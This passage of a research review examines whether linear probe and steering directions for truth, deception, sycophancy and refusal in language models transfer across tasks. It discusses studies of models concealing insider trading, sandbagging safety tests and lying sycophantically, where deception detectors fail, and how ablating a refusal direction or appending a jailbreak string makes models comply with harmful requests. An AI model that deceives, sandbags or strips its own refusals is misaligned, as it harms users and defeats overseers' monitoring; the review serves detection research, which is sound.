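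The two-dimensional account fits this pattern. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. By the formula above, the affirmative and negated directions would have a cosine of about −0.6. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had studied the model, each explained about 33%, so the cosine would be near zero. After that, the general direction explained more of the variance than the other. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of this earlier in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the axes for affirmative and negated sentences pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then lay at right angles, and eventually aligned.

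In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They succeeded on four in both the 13-billion-parameter version and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The researchers also base their argument on the finding that the type of probe made little difference in the better models.

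The criterion for success was an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe could pass while performing barely better than chance. If each topic were an independent coin flip, four or more passes out of six would happen about a third of the time. Zero passes, the smallest model's result, would happen only one time in 64, which suggests that its directions consistently reversed.

Bao and colleagues also tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12 in the base version and layer 13 in the instruction-tuned one, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. The two-dimensional account predicts a mixed result there, and a later layer of the same model might have passed on every topic. Bao and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter model at a similar relative depth, layer 33 of 80. It may have done better because it completes the same transition earlier.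 Their experiment can't distinguish between a small model that lacks a general truth direction and one that forms it in a later layer.

The choice of layer can't explain every failure, though. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, well past the middle. Plausible causes include the weaker abilities of the model, which dates from early 2023, and the shortage of negated sentences in the training data.

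As a control, Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about animals. These probes had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. So the probes on the trained model, unlike the sentiment probes on BERT, depend on something the model learned. But the model also learns associations, such as the one between "Paris" and "France", so the control doesn't show that the probes detect truth.

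### Judging statements and judging one's own answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the most negative conclusion. They had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They then trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct, as judged by another model. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly failed between trivia, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59).

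Calling the directions "orthogonal" overstates this result. In the main model's 3,584 dimensions, unrelated directions would have cosines near zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 would be much larger than expected by chance. The failures to transfer are better evidence than the cosines. Performance also dropped substantially when Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.

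Poulis and colleagues found almost the opposite for arithmetic. A probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated ones and conjunctions of two facts. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues used layer 25 for this result, and Azizian and colleagues' results were about the same at the last layer as at 75% of the model's depth, which is around layer 24. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to come from the model or the layer.

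The two studies' results probably differ because they used different labels. Poulis and colleagues labeled each statement as true or false, while Azizian and colleagues labeled whether the model's own answer was correct. A probe can predict errors from signs that a question is difficult or an answer is uncertain, and those signs may differ between trivia and word problems. The datasets also differ in length and format, so isolating the cause would require testing both kinds of label on the same questions.

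Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements and used it to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The probe kept 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% before filtering. This means it removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones, so it carried over to trivia answers but missed most errors.

Transfer can also fail when the label stays the same. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information that the transferred probe missed. Poulis and colleagues attribute the failure to the need to keep track of intermediate results, but the harder statements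 are also longer, which could also explain it.

Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, they got a direction nearly at right angles to the one without the question. Changes of style may matter less. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a change of linguistic register left the truth direction largely intact, while negation and a change of dataset caused failures.

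### One general direction or a sum of narrow ones?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile these findings. It proposes that a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it can fail to transfer even if a general direction exists.

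They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. However, Gemini wrote most of the statements, and the team chose the layer and type of probe by how well probes transferred among these same five types. On two datasets of lies, the AUROC fell to about 0.55. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the instruction and counts as the lie.

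A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that general truth directions exist. They are right in the sense that a single direction separated true from false statements in every domain, but a sum of unrelated directions could do the same. Suppose each of seven domains has its own truth direction, at right angles to the others, with the true and false averages four standard deviations apart. Suppose also that activations from the other domains have a third of that standard deviation along it. The sum of all seven directions would then have an AUROC of about 0.99 in every domain, even though no two domains share a truth direction, and it would be useless on an eighth such domain.

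Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets together did almost as well as probes trained on each one separately, and so did the sum of the seven separate probes. To show that the domains share a direction, a researcher has to train on all but one and test on the one left out, and their probes did poorly on that test.

The dishonesty prompt gives another reason for doubt. Its labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a direction that tracked only literal truth would score near 1 on ordinary statements and near 0 with this prompt. The joint probe scored well on both, so it must also use something that changes with the prompt. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of narrower ones, partly because steering along a general direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while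 steering along most of the narrow directions improved it.

Their explanation of when probes transfer is less informative than it looks. For two probe directions w_A and w_B, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, they compute the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Across pairs of domains, this expression explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But the expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. One probe was trained on the test domain, so its scores closely follow the labels, and any probe that correlates strongly with it must classify well. If the test-domain probe's scores matched the labels exactly and the other probe's scores were normally distributed within each class, correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 would give AUROCs of 0.5, 0.79 and 1.0. The near-perfect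 fit therefore follows mostly from the algebra, regardless of what the probes detect.

The measure does show why an ordinary cosine can understate how similarly two probes behave. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimension below 100. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions, which lowers their cosine, and still give almost the same scores. This could explain some of the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues reported, but not their probes' failures to transfer.

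### Which version of the claim stands

The evidence suggests that truth directions carry over less widely than originally claimed. In several open models with up to 70 billion parameters, activations in the middle and later layers contain a linear signal that separates simple true statements from false ones across many subjects, including when the statements are negated. Researchers can find it more reliably by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The same direction does not reliably detect errors in the model's own answers, mistakes in statements that require counting, or lies told to please a user.

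A model could acquire such a signal only by learning to predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict what came next. Such training rewards tracking whether the surrounding text is reliable, which may be why prompts and personas affect truth probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, reports that many probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

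Even the narrower claim may not be about truth itself. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that coincide with truth in almost any labeled dataset, such as being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. Negation doesn't rule these out, because if most people believe that Paris is in France, they also reject the claim that it isn't. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from common belief. Researchers need statements they can label confidently, so it's hard to avoid ones that most informed people already accept.

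## Do deception and sycophancy directions carry over to other forms of the behavior?

Deception and sycophancy directions carry over to some other forms of the behavior but not to others. A probe trained on instructions to be deceptive can detect concealed insider trading, yet score honest answers as more deceptive than lies when the lie is a false "I do not know". Sycophancy directions transfer well between factual claims and opinions in one model and poorly in another. Failure to transfer doesn't necessarily mean the original direction was meaningless, because a word like "deception" or "sycophancy" may cover several mechanisms.

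### Apollo Research's probes

Much of this work starts from probes by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each training pair contains the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive.

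Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rebuilt these pairs for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one pair, both replies are "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which stops before it becomes true or false. Any difference between the activations on the reply must therefore come from the instruction.

Apollo's researchers tested their probe on situations unlike the training pairs, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety test (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC on such tests was above 0.96, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. But it sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. The Apollo researchers cautioned that current probes were not robust enough to be the only defense against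 deception.

Bajwa and Poesio's version did almost as well on AI Liar, a set of 27 scenarios, where their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992. It did much worse on Roleplaying, where the model plays characters with a reason to lie. Their best probe there reached 0.706, compared with 0.964 for Apollo's probe on the larger model. AI Liar resembles the training pairs in that its honest and deceptive examples contain the same question and answer, and only the system prompt makes the answer a lie. In Roleplaying, the prompt stays the same and the answer changes.

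Bajwa and Poesio think model size may explain the gap with Apollo. They also cite a probe for detecting high-stakes conversations that scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 on one with 70 billion. That gain of 0.03 is far smaller than the 0.26 gap on Roleplaying. Deception probes may depend more on scale, but these numbers aren't enough to tell. Running the same procedure on the larger model would settle the question.

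Lies about a new topic are a much easier test for a probe than a new form of deception. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. All the lies used one template, so the experiment did not test other forms of deception.

### A false "I do not know"

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test lie detectors on more varied lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, divided into seven datasets. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

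*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) found that probes trained on pairs like Apollo's did little better than chance on most of the datasets. It measured accuracy at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. This is more demanding than AUROC, because a probe can rank every lie above every honest answer and still flag no lies if all the scores fall below the threshold.

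On one dataset, the benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies (AUROC 0.12). In this dataset, the model is given a hazardous question, such as one about biological weapons, and has to report whether it knows the answer. It lies by denying knowledge that it has shown elsewhere.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai found the same reversal in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026). They trained probes on fabrications from a separate dataset, then tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths in the model and for a probe trained on half of the test dataset and scored on the other half.

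| Held-out lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a fabrication is inverted when it falsely denies hazardous knowledge, but the wording of the replies could explain the result more simply. In Al Zami and colleagues' Llama data for this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, while most honest replies do not. A rule that flagged every denial would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations, and the opposite rule would have an AUROC of 0.084. A probe that gave denials a low score for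 any reason could therefore have an AUROC near 0.12, even if it contained no information about lying.

The same confound weakens the evidence in the last column. If Mistral's lies take the same form as Llama's, a probe trained on this dataset could reach about 0.95 mostly by recognizing denials. The activations for that column were also recorded at a different point. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer, and recorded the activation there. The difference between the columns therefore does not measure transfer alone.

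The result also depends on the layer. On the wrong-answer dataset, Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.31 between the two depths. Llama's AUROC of 0.12 comes from layer 20 of 80. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at the middle layer, and it ranked the denials well but still flagged none of the lies at the 1% threshold.

Moustafa and colleagues then compared training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. At the shallower depth, exaggerations worked best for one dataset and fabrications for another, while omissions worked best for denied knowledge at both depths. A mixture of all three was never best. They did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, so the ordering is tentative.

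### Matching the probe to the deception

The wording of the training instruction may affect a probe's performance more than any other choice a researcher makes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens. The instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B. On Gemma, the layer accounted for 2.7% and the factual statements for 2.5%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma probes used only three layers.

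Changing the facts made little difference. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but a probe that detected only the wording of the instruction would show the same pattern.

They also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with different scenarios:

- Apollo's default instruction gave an average AUROC of 0.689.
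- The best single probe, chosen with 50 examples from each of three test datasets, gave 0.721.
- The best of the 16 specialized probes for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, gave 0.797.

The researchers used the test results to pick each probe, so the last figure doesn't estimate how well a detector would do on a new form of deception. Noise explains only part of the gain, because a probe chosen on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Still, a probe can be reliably best on a dataset without matching the type of deception in it.

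They tested the matching more directly by generating a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the default probe for 12. These results support some specialization among the probes. However, both the training instructions and the test prompts told a model to practice the named type of deception, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain when a model deceives without being told to.

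In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies labeled it honest. The researchers suggest that the default probe may respond to a conflict with the assigned role, while the other probe may respond to whether the statement is correct.

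The probes for the 16 types fell into three groups and one outlier. In the tightest group, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave closely correlated scores (about 0.85 on average). White lies would therefore be an easy held-out test for a probe trained on exaggeration, even though the two are classed as different types.

### Deception with and without an instruction

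In practice, models that deceive users usually do so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without instructions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive.

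Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The 0.918 may be slightly too high because Luikham compared several combinations of token positions, and this was the best result, from training at the last token of the prompt and testing on the reply.

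Telling omissions from fabrications was harder. A classifier trained on instructed replies correctly identified 99.5% of the honest spontaneous replies, but only 39% of the omissions and 16% of the fabrications. It may have missed the others because scores shifted toward "honest" in the spontaneous setting, which would leave some of the ranking intact. Luikham never trained a classifier on fabrications alone and tested it on omissions, so the study measures transfer to a new setting but not to a new form of deception.

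Steering with the fabrication direction from instructed examples also carried over to spontaneous fabrication. On prompts without an instruction, adding that direction raised a judge's fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the direction from spontaneous examples raised it to 46. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of the model's spontaneous fabrications into honest responses, compared with 35% for random directions, although there were few fabrications.

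These results suggest that instructed and spontaneous deception share a mechanism in this model, but the scenarios are similar enough to allow another explanation. GPT-5 mini wrote all of them, and each includes the true fact in the prompt. A probe could do well in both settings by detecting whether the reply agrees with that fact. Such a probe would not help when the model lies about something the prompt doesn't mention.

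### Looking for the part that transfers

A probe can fail on a new form of deception even when a different direction in the same activations would detect both the new form and the one it was trained on. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on the Roleplaying data and tested them on sandbagging and on two stages of an insider-trading scenario, in which the model reports a trade and then answers a direct question about it.

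They computed the 100 leading principal components of the training activations, then added components one at a time, keeping whichever one most improved the AUROC on the new data. The probe's weights always came from Roleplaying. Between 8 and 15 components were enough:

| Method | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
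| Components chosen by a language model from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

Yoo and Skapars conclude that a transferable subspace exists. The result in the second row is weaker evidence for that than it appears, even though they scored it on examples they hadn't used to choose the components. If the Roleplaying labels were meaningless, the probe's weight on each component would have a random sign, and about half of the 100 signs would be right for sandbagging by chance. A search guided by sandbagging labels could keep those components and discard the rest. If the signal were spread evenly over 100 independent components that together gave an AUROC of 0.95, the half with the right signs would give about 0.88, assuming weights of equal size. Repeating the search after shuffling the Roleplaying labels would measure this effect.

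The third row avoids the problem. A language model read the Roleplaying examples at either end of each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to generalize. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the highest rating in two runs, without labels from the new data. This closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. For insider trading, at least, the original probe failed partly because it gave too much weight to features specific to the Roleplaying data.

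### Sycophancy in different subjects and forms

Several sycophancy studies change the topic but keep the form of the behavior. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on replies to a professor who states a belief about cities, translations, companies or other facts, then tested them on the same exchange about arithmetic. The best AUROC was 0.879. In the training data, 29% of the honest replies also agree with the professor, because the professor is right. If the arithmetic data have the same share, a probe that detected only agreement would score about 0.855. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut. SteerCheck's tests in which the user is right were designed to detect it.

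Raj steered four models with directions built from questions about either politics or natural language processing (NLP), then tested each direction on the other subject. Each model was steered both positively and negatively on each subject, which gave 16 conditions. The average effect had the intended sign in 14 conditions, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in nine of those. In one condition, steering Mistral on political questions clearly had the opposite effect.

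Among the nine conditions with a clear effect in the original subject, a median of 46.5% of the effect carried over. This figure compares effects on different questions, some of which may be easier to influence than others. In Llama 3.1, for example, the NLP direction reduced sycophancy by 0.264 on NLP questions and by 0.070 on political ones, but the direction built from political questions reduced it by even less on political questions, 0.032. On NLP questions, the political direction reduced sycophancy by 0.085, about a third of the NLP direction's effect.

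*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* builds a probe and a steering vector from each of two forms of sycophancy and tests them on the other form. In the factual form, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts the claim when the user pushes back. In the opinion form, the model declines to take a side, then adopts the user's view when the user pushes back.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
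|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual examples | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion examples | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion examples | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual examples | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Steering followed the same pattern. In Gemma, either vector changed the rate of either form of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points over the range of strengths tested. In Llama, the factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19, while the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11.

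The researchers conclude that Gemma has a largely shared representation of the two forms and Llama has more distinct ones. Probes and steering agree on this, which makes it more convincing than either result alone. However, each model wrote its own replies, and a text-only classifier did almost as well as the probes within each form. Llama may use different words when it gives in on a fact than when it adopts an opinion. Training the text classifier on one form and testing it on the other would check this. If it also transferred well for Gemma and badly for Llama, the difference between the models could lie in the wording of their replies rather than in their representations.

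Using a separate vector for each form reduced sycophancy more than using one combined vector. With the combined vector, the lowest rates the researchers could reach in Llama without too many unusable replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With two vectors at separately chosen strengths, they were 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths give more settings to choose from.

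Mahadik and Skapars found that five existing sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with probes transferring well within each cluster but poorly between them. Deception datasets showed no such clusters. Mahadik and Skapars ask whether the clusters are a product of how they built their persona axis, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the clusters also appear with probes trained on the original activations. The source of the data might fully explain them, since three of the datasets come from one benchmark and could cluster because they share a question style.

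Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead. They used system prompts to give Gemma-2-9B three personas, which agreed out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict, and tested these and a neutral persona on 948 situations. A probe identified the persona perfectly from layer 14 onward, while a language model reading only the replies was right 58% of the time.

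That comparison favors the probe, because the model's activations can carry information from the system prompt and the judge saw only the output. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the personas and used situations designed to provoke each kind of agreement. The probe was still 96.7% accurate, but the situations differed in wording, and they acknowledge that this could explain the result. A probe trained with personas and tested without them reached 81.7% accuracy after they corrected for a constant shift between the two settings.

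Jain and colleagues found that the three modes share a dominant direction and differ mainly in smaller components, so a sycophancy direction could transfer between the modes even though they separate perfectly. This suggests that a direction built from two modes would work on the third, but they did not test this. They also subtracted the same neutral activations for every mode, which makes the directions more alike, as it did for the refusal categories.

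### Persona directions as a remedy

Mahadik and Skapars proposed contrasting deceptive and honest personas to improve transfer, since variation between roles should cancel features specific to any one role. When they trained probes using only the three leading persona components, transfer improved for most pairs of datasets. The gains were mainly in pairs where transfer had been poor, and it got worse for a few pairs where it had been good.

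Al Zami and colleagues tested the idea on Liars' Bench with models of up to 70 billion parameters. At layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, the original persona direction had an AUROC of 0.148 on denied hazardous knowledge, almost as bad as the benchmark's probe. The eight deceptive roles mislead by controlling what they disclose, and none pretends not to know something. The researchers added four roles that deny knowledge they have, along with six honest counterparts.

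At the middle layer, the new direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset in three of four models. It failed in Qwen, even with another set of roles that Qwen played more consistently. On Llama, it beat directions built from randomly chosen personas, but it improved on the original direction by no more than random additions to the roles could. With the denial data excluded, a probe trained on several datasets together did about as well (0.915 and 0.917). Persona directions have the advantage of needing no labeled lies, but a more varied training set may improve transfer just as much.

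They then tested whether the direction separated false denials from honest ones or only detected denials. In Llama, they selected 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Every persona direction at the middle layer scored within the range of random directions on these replies. The three main persona directions also fell within the random range in Qwen and reached only its edge in Gemma, but the original persona direction exceeded it in Mistral. The extra roles had therefore improved the overall score mainly by making the direction respond to the wording of a denial.

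To detect whether a model could answer a question, the researchers built a separate direction from 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denial after every question, so the wording of the reply could not distinguish the two sets. This direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. However, the questions themselves still differed enough that a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. A second direction, built from more closely matched questions, met all 11 criteria they had set in advance.

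Neither approach produces a reliable lie detector yet. With the threshold set to flag 1% of a dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught even half of the lies in any model.

A persona direction can also reduce sycophancy even when it is largely independent of the sycophancy direction. In their capitulation study, Aamir and Bin Adil cite experiments in which personas of doubt and scrutiny achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from a targeted vector, while preserving accuracy when the user was right. The persona direction may have made the model check claims more carefully instead of making it less eager to please.

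### An artifact or several mechanisms?

How much a failed transfer reveals depends on what the researchers held out.

| Study | Direction built from | Tested on | Whole modes held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Instructions to be honest or deceptive | Insider trading, sandbagging and others | Yes |
| Bajwa and Poesio, deception | The same kind of instructions | AI Liar and Roleplaying | Yes, but AI Liar shares the training design |
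| *Rift* | Lies about one topic | Lies about other topics | No, only topics |
| *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* | Instructions for many types of deception | Ten other datasets | Yes for the default probe; the best scores used test labels |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Fabrication, omission or exaggeration | Four other kinds of lie | Yes |
| Luikham | Instructed or spontaneous deception | The other setting | The setting, but not fabrication or omission |
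| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Insider trading and sandbagging | Yes, except when target labels chose the components |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Personas | Liars' Bench | Mostly; they added roles to address one failure |
| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy | Factual claims | Arithmetic | No, only subjects |
| Raj | NLP or political questions | The other subject | No, only subjects |
| *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* | Factual or opinion sycophancy | The other form | Yes |
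| Mahadik and Skapars, sycophancy probes | One dataset | Four others | Only datasets |
| Jain and colleagues | Three modes | The same three modes | No |

If a direction separates new examples of one form of a behavior but fails on another form, it may reflect only the wording or format of the original examples, or it may track a real mechanism that the other form doesn't use. Both explanations predict a high score on held-out examples from the original dataset and a low score on the other form, so researchers need other results to tell them apart.

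| Test | If the direction is an artifact | If the modes use different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| A second, independently written dataset of the same mode | The direction fails | The direction works |
| Examples of the original mode with identical wording in both classes | The score falls toward chance | The score holds up |
| A text-only classifier trained and tested on the same data | It can show the same pattern of transfer | It need not |
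| Steering on new prompts | Little effect specific to the behavior | A strong effect on one mode and a weak one on the other |

The first test in the table would be the most informative, but it needs at least two datasets for each mode. Most of the studies have only one per mode, so when the mode changes, the author, format and question style change too. Mahadik and Skapars' clusters look like what different mechanisms would produce, but differences between the sources of the datasets could also explain them.

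A low cosine between two directions is a poor substitute for testing directly whether they transfer. In Luikham's study, the instructed and spontaneous directions had cosines of about 0.5 on the replies, but at the last token of the prompt the cosines were only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Yet directions from that last token steered both settings. These findings don't contradict each other, because the cosines come from layer 35 and the steering used layers 19 to 32, but the apparent overlap depends heavily on where a researcher measures it.

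The evidence suggests that the reversal on denied hazardous knowledge is an artifact of the replies' wording, which alone can produce both the reversal and the high scores of probes trained on that dataset. Persona directions also mostly lost their advantage when the wording was identical. These results undermine the claim that the model represents this kind of lie as the opposite of a fabrication. Apollo's original direction is still meaningful, since it worked on several other forms of deception.

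In Llama, the two forms of sycophancy are somewhat more likely to have different mechanisms, because each vector steered its own form two to three times as strongly as the other vector did. Steering with random vectors would show how much of the weaker effect was general disturbance. If the result holds, the number of mechanisms behind sycophancy depends on the model, since the same procedure found a largely shared direction in Gemma.

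Ying and colleagues provide another reason to take the second explanation seriously. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to act as assistants. Probes transferred much better between ordinary true statements and sycophantic lies in the base models than in the assistant versions. If both versions were given the same texts, any confound in the wording was present for both, so the drop suggests that the further training changed how the model represents sycophantic lies. The further training could also have changed how strongly the activations reflect the confound. Testing both versions on texts with controlled wording would reveal this.

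## Does successful steering or ablation validate a direction?

If steering or ablation changes a model's behavior on new prompts, that is evidence for the direction, because a difference of means is not guaranteed to have this effect. Steering can show that moving activations along the direction is enough to change the behavior, and ablation can show that the model relies on something along it. Neither shows what the direction represents. Some directions detect a behavior perfectly but steer it badly, and some shift it the wrong way on many inputs or change related behaviors that nobody measured.

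### A result the construction does not guarantee

If a refusal direction has only been shown to separate the prompts used to build it, a critic can object that random labels would do as well, since the average in-sample gap, |v|², is positive for any labels. A researcher can answer this objection by adding the direction to the model's activations on new, harmless prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe, and showing that the model now refuses them. The way the direction was built doesn't guarantee this result, and a direction built from unrelated sentences with random labels would usually fail to produce it.

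This answer works only if the researcher measures the model's behavior. Adding αv to an activation raises its score along v by α|v|², and ablation sets that score to zero, whatever the labels mean. If a researcher steers along a "deception direction" and reports that a probe built on the same direction now detects more deception, the result is circular again. Moving the probe to a later layer helps little, because each layer adds to the activation it receives and much of the added vector carries forward.

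### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide the best case for this kind of validation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-of-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and several token positions. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose one direction per model, looking for one that changed refusals under both steering and ablation and otherwise changed the model little.

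The final tests used 100 harmful instructions from another benchmark and 100 harmless ones, and the team filtered the earlier data to prevent overlap. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics stayed close to the originals in most models. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in every model family, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each. This may be because some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and misinformation.

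Arditi and colleagues also changed the prompt instead of the activations. In the smallest Qwen model, they appended a string that stops the model from refusing. The activations' alignment with the direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts, while a random string of the same length left it high. The direction therefore tracked refusal even when the prompt was changed without using the direction, although this test covered only one string in one model.

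These results don't establish that "refusal" is the right name for the direction. The positive prompts were harmful and the models usually refused them, so a direction for harm or danger could pass the same tests. In one example, Gemma 7B, with the direction added, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and call their paper "more of an existence proof" of such a direction. Removing the direction also had much less effect on the Llama 2 models when the default system prompt was in place, so those models have some other way to avoid complying.

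Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked them by adding and removing them before relying on them. It contrasted prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, which fits the name "refusal direction" better than contrasting harmful with harmless prompts.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two complications from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in which any direction can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction from a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed refusal. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the tokens after the instruction, which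 gives some support to the name "refusal".

### Sufficiency and necessity

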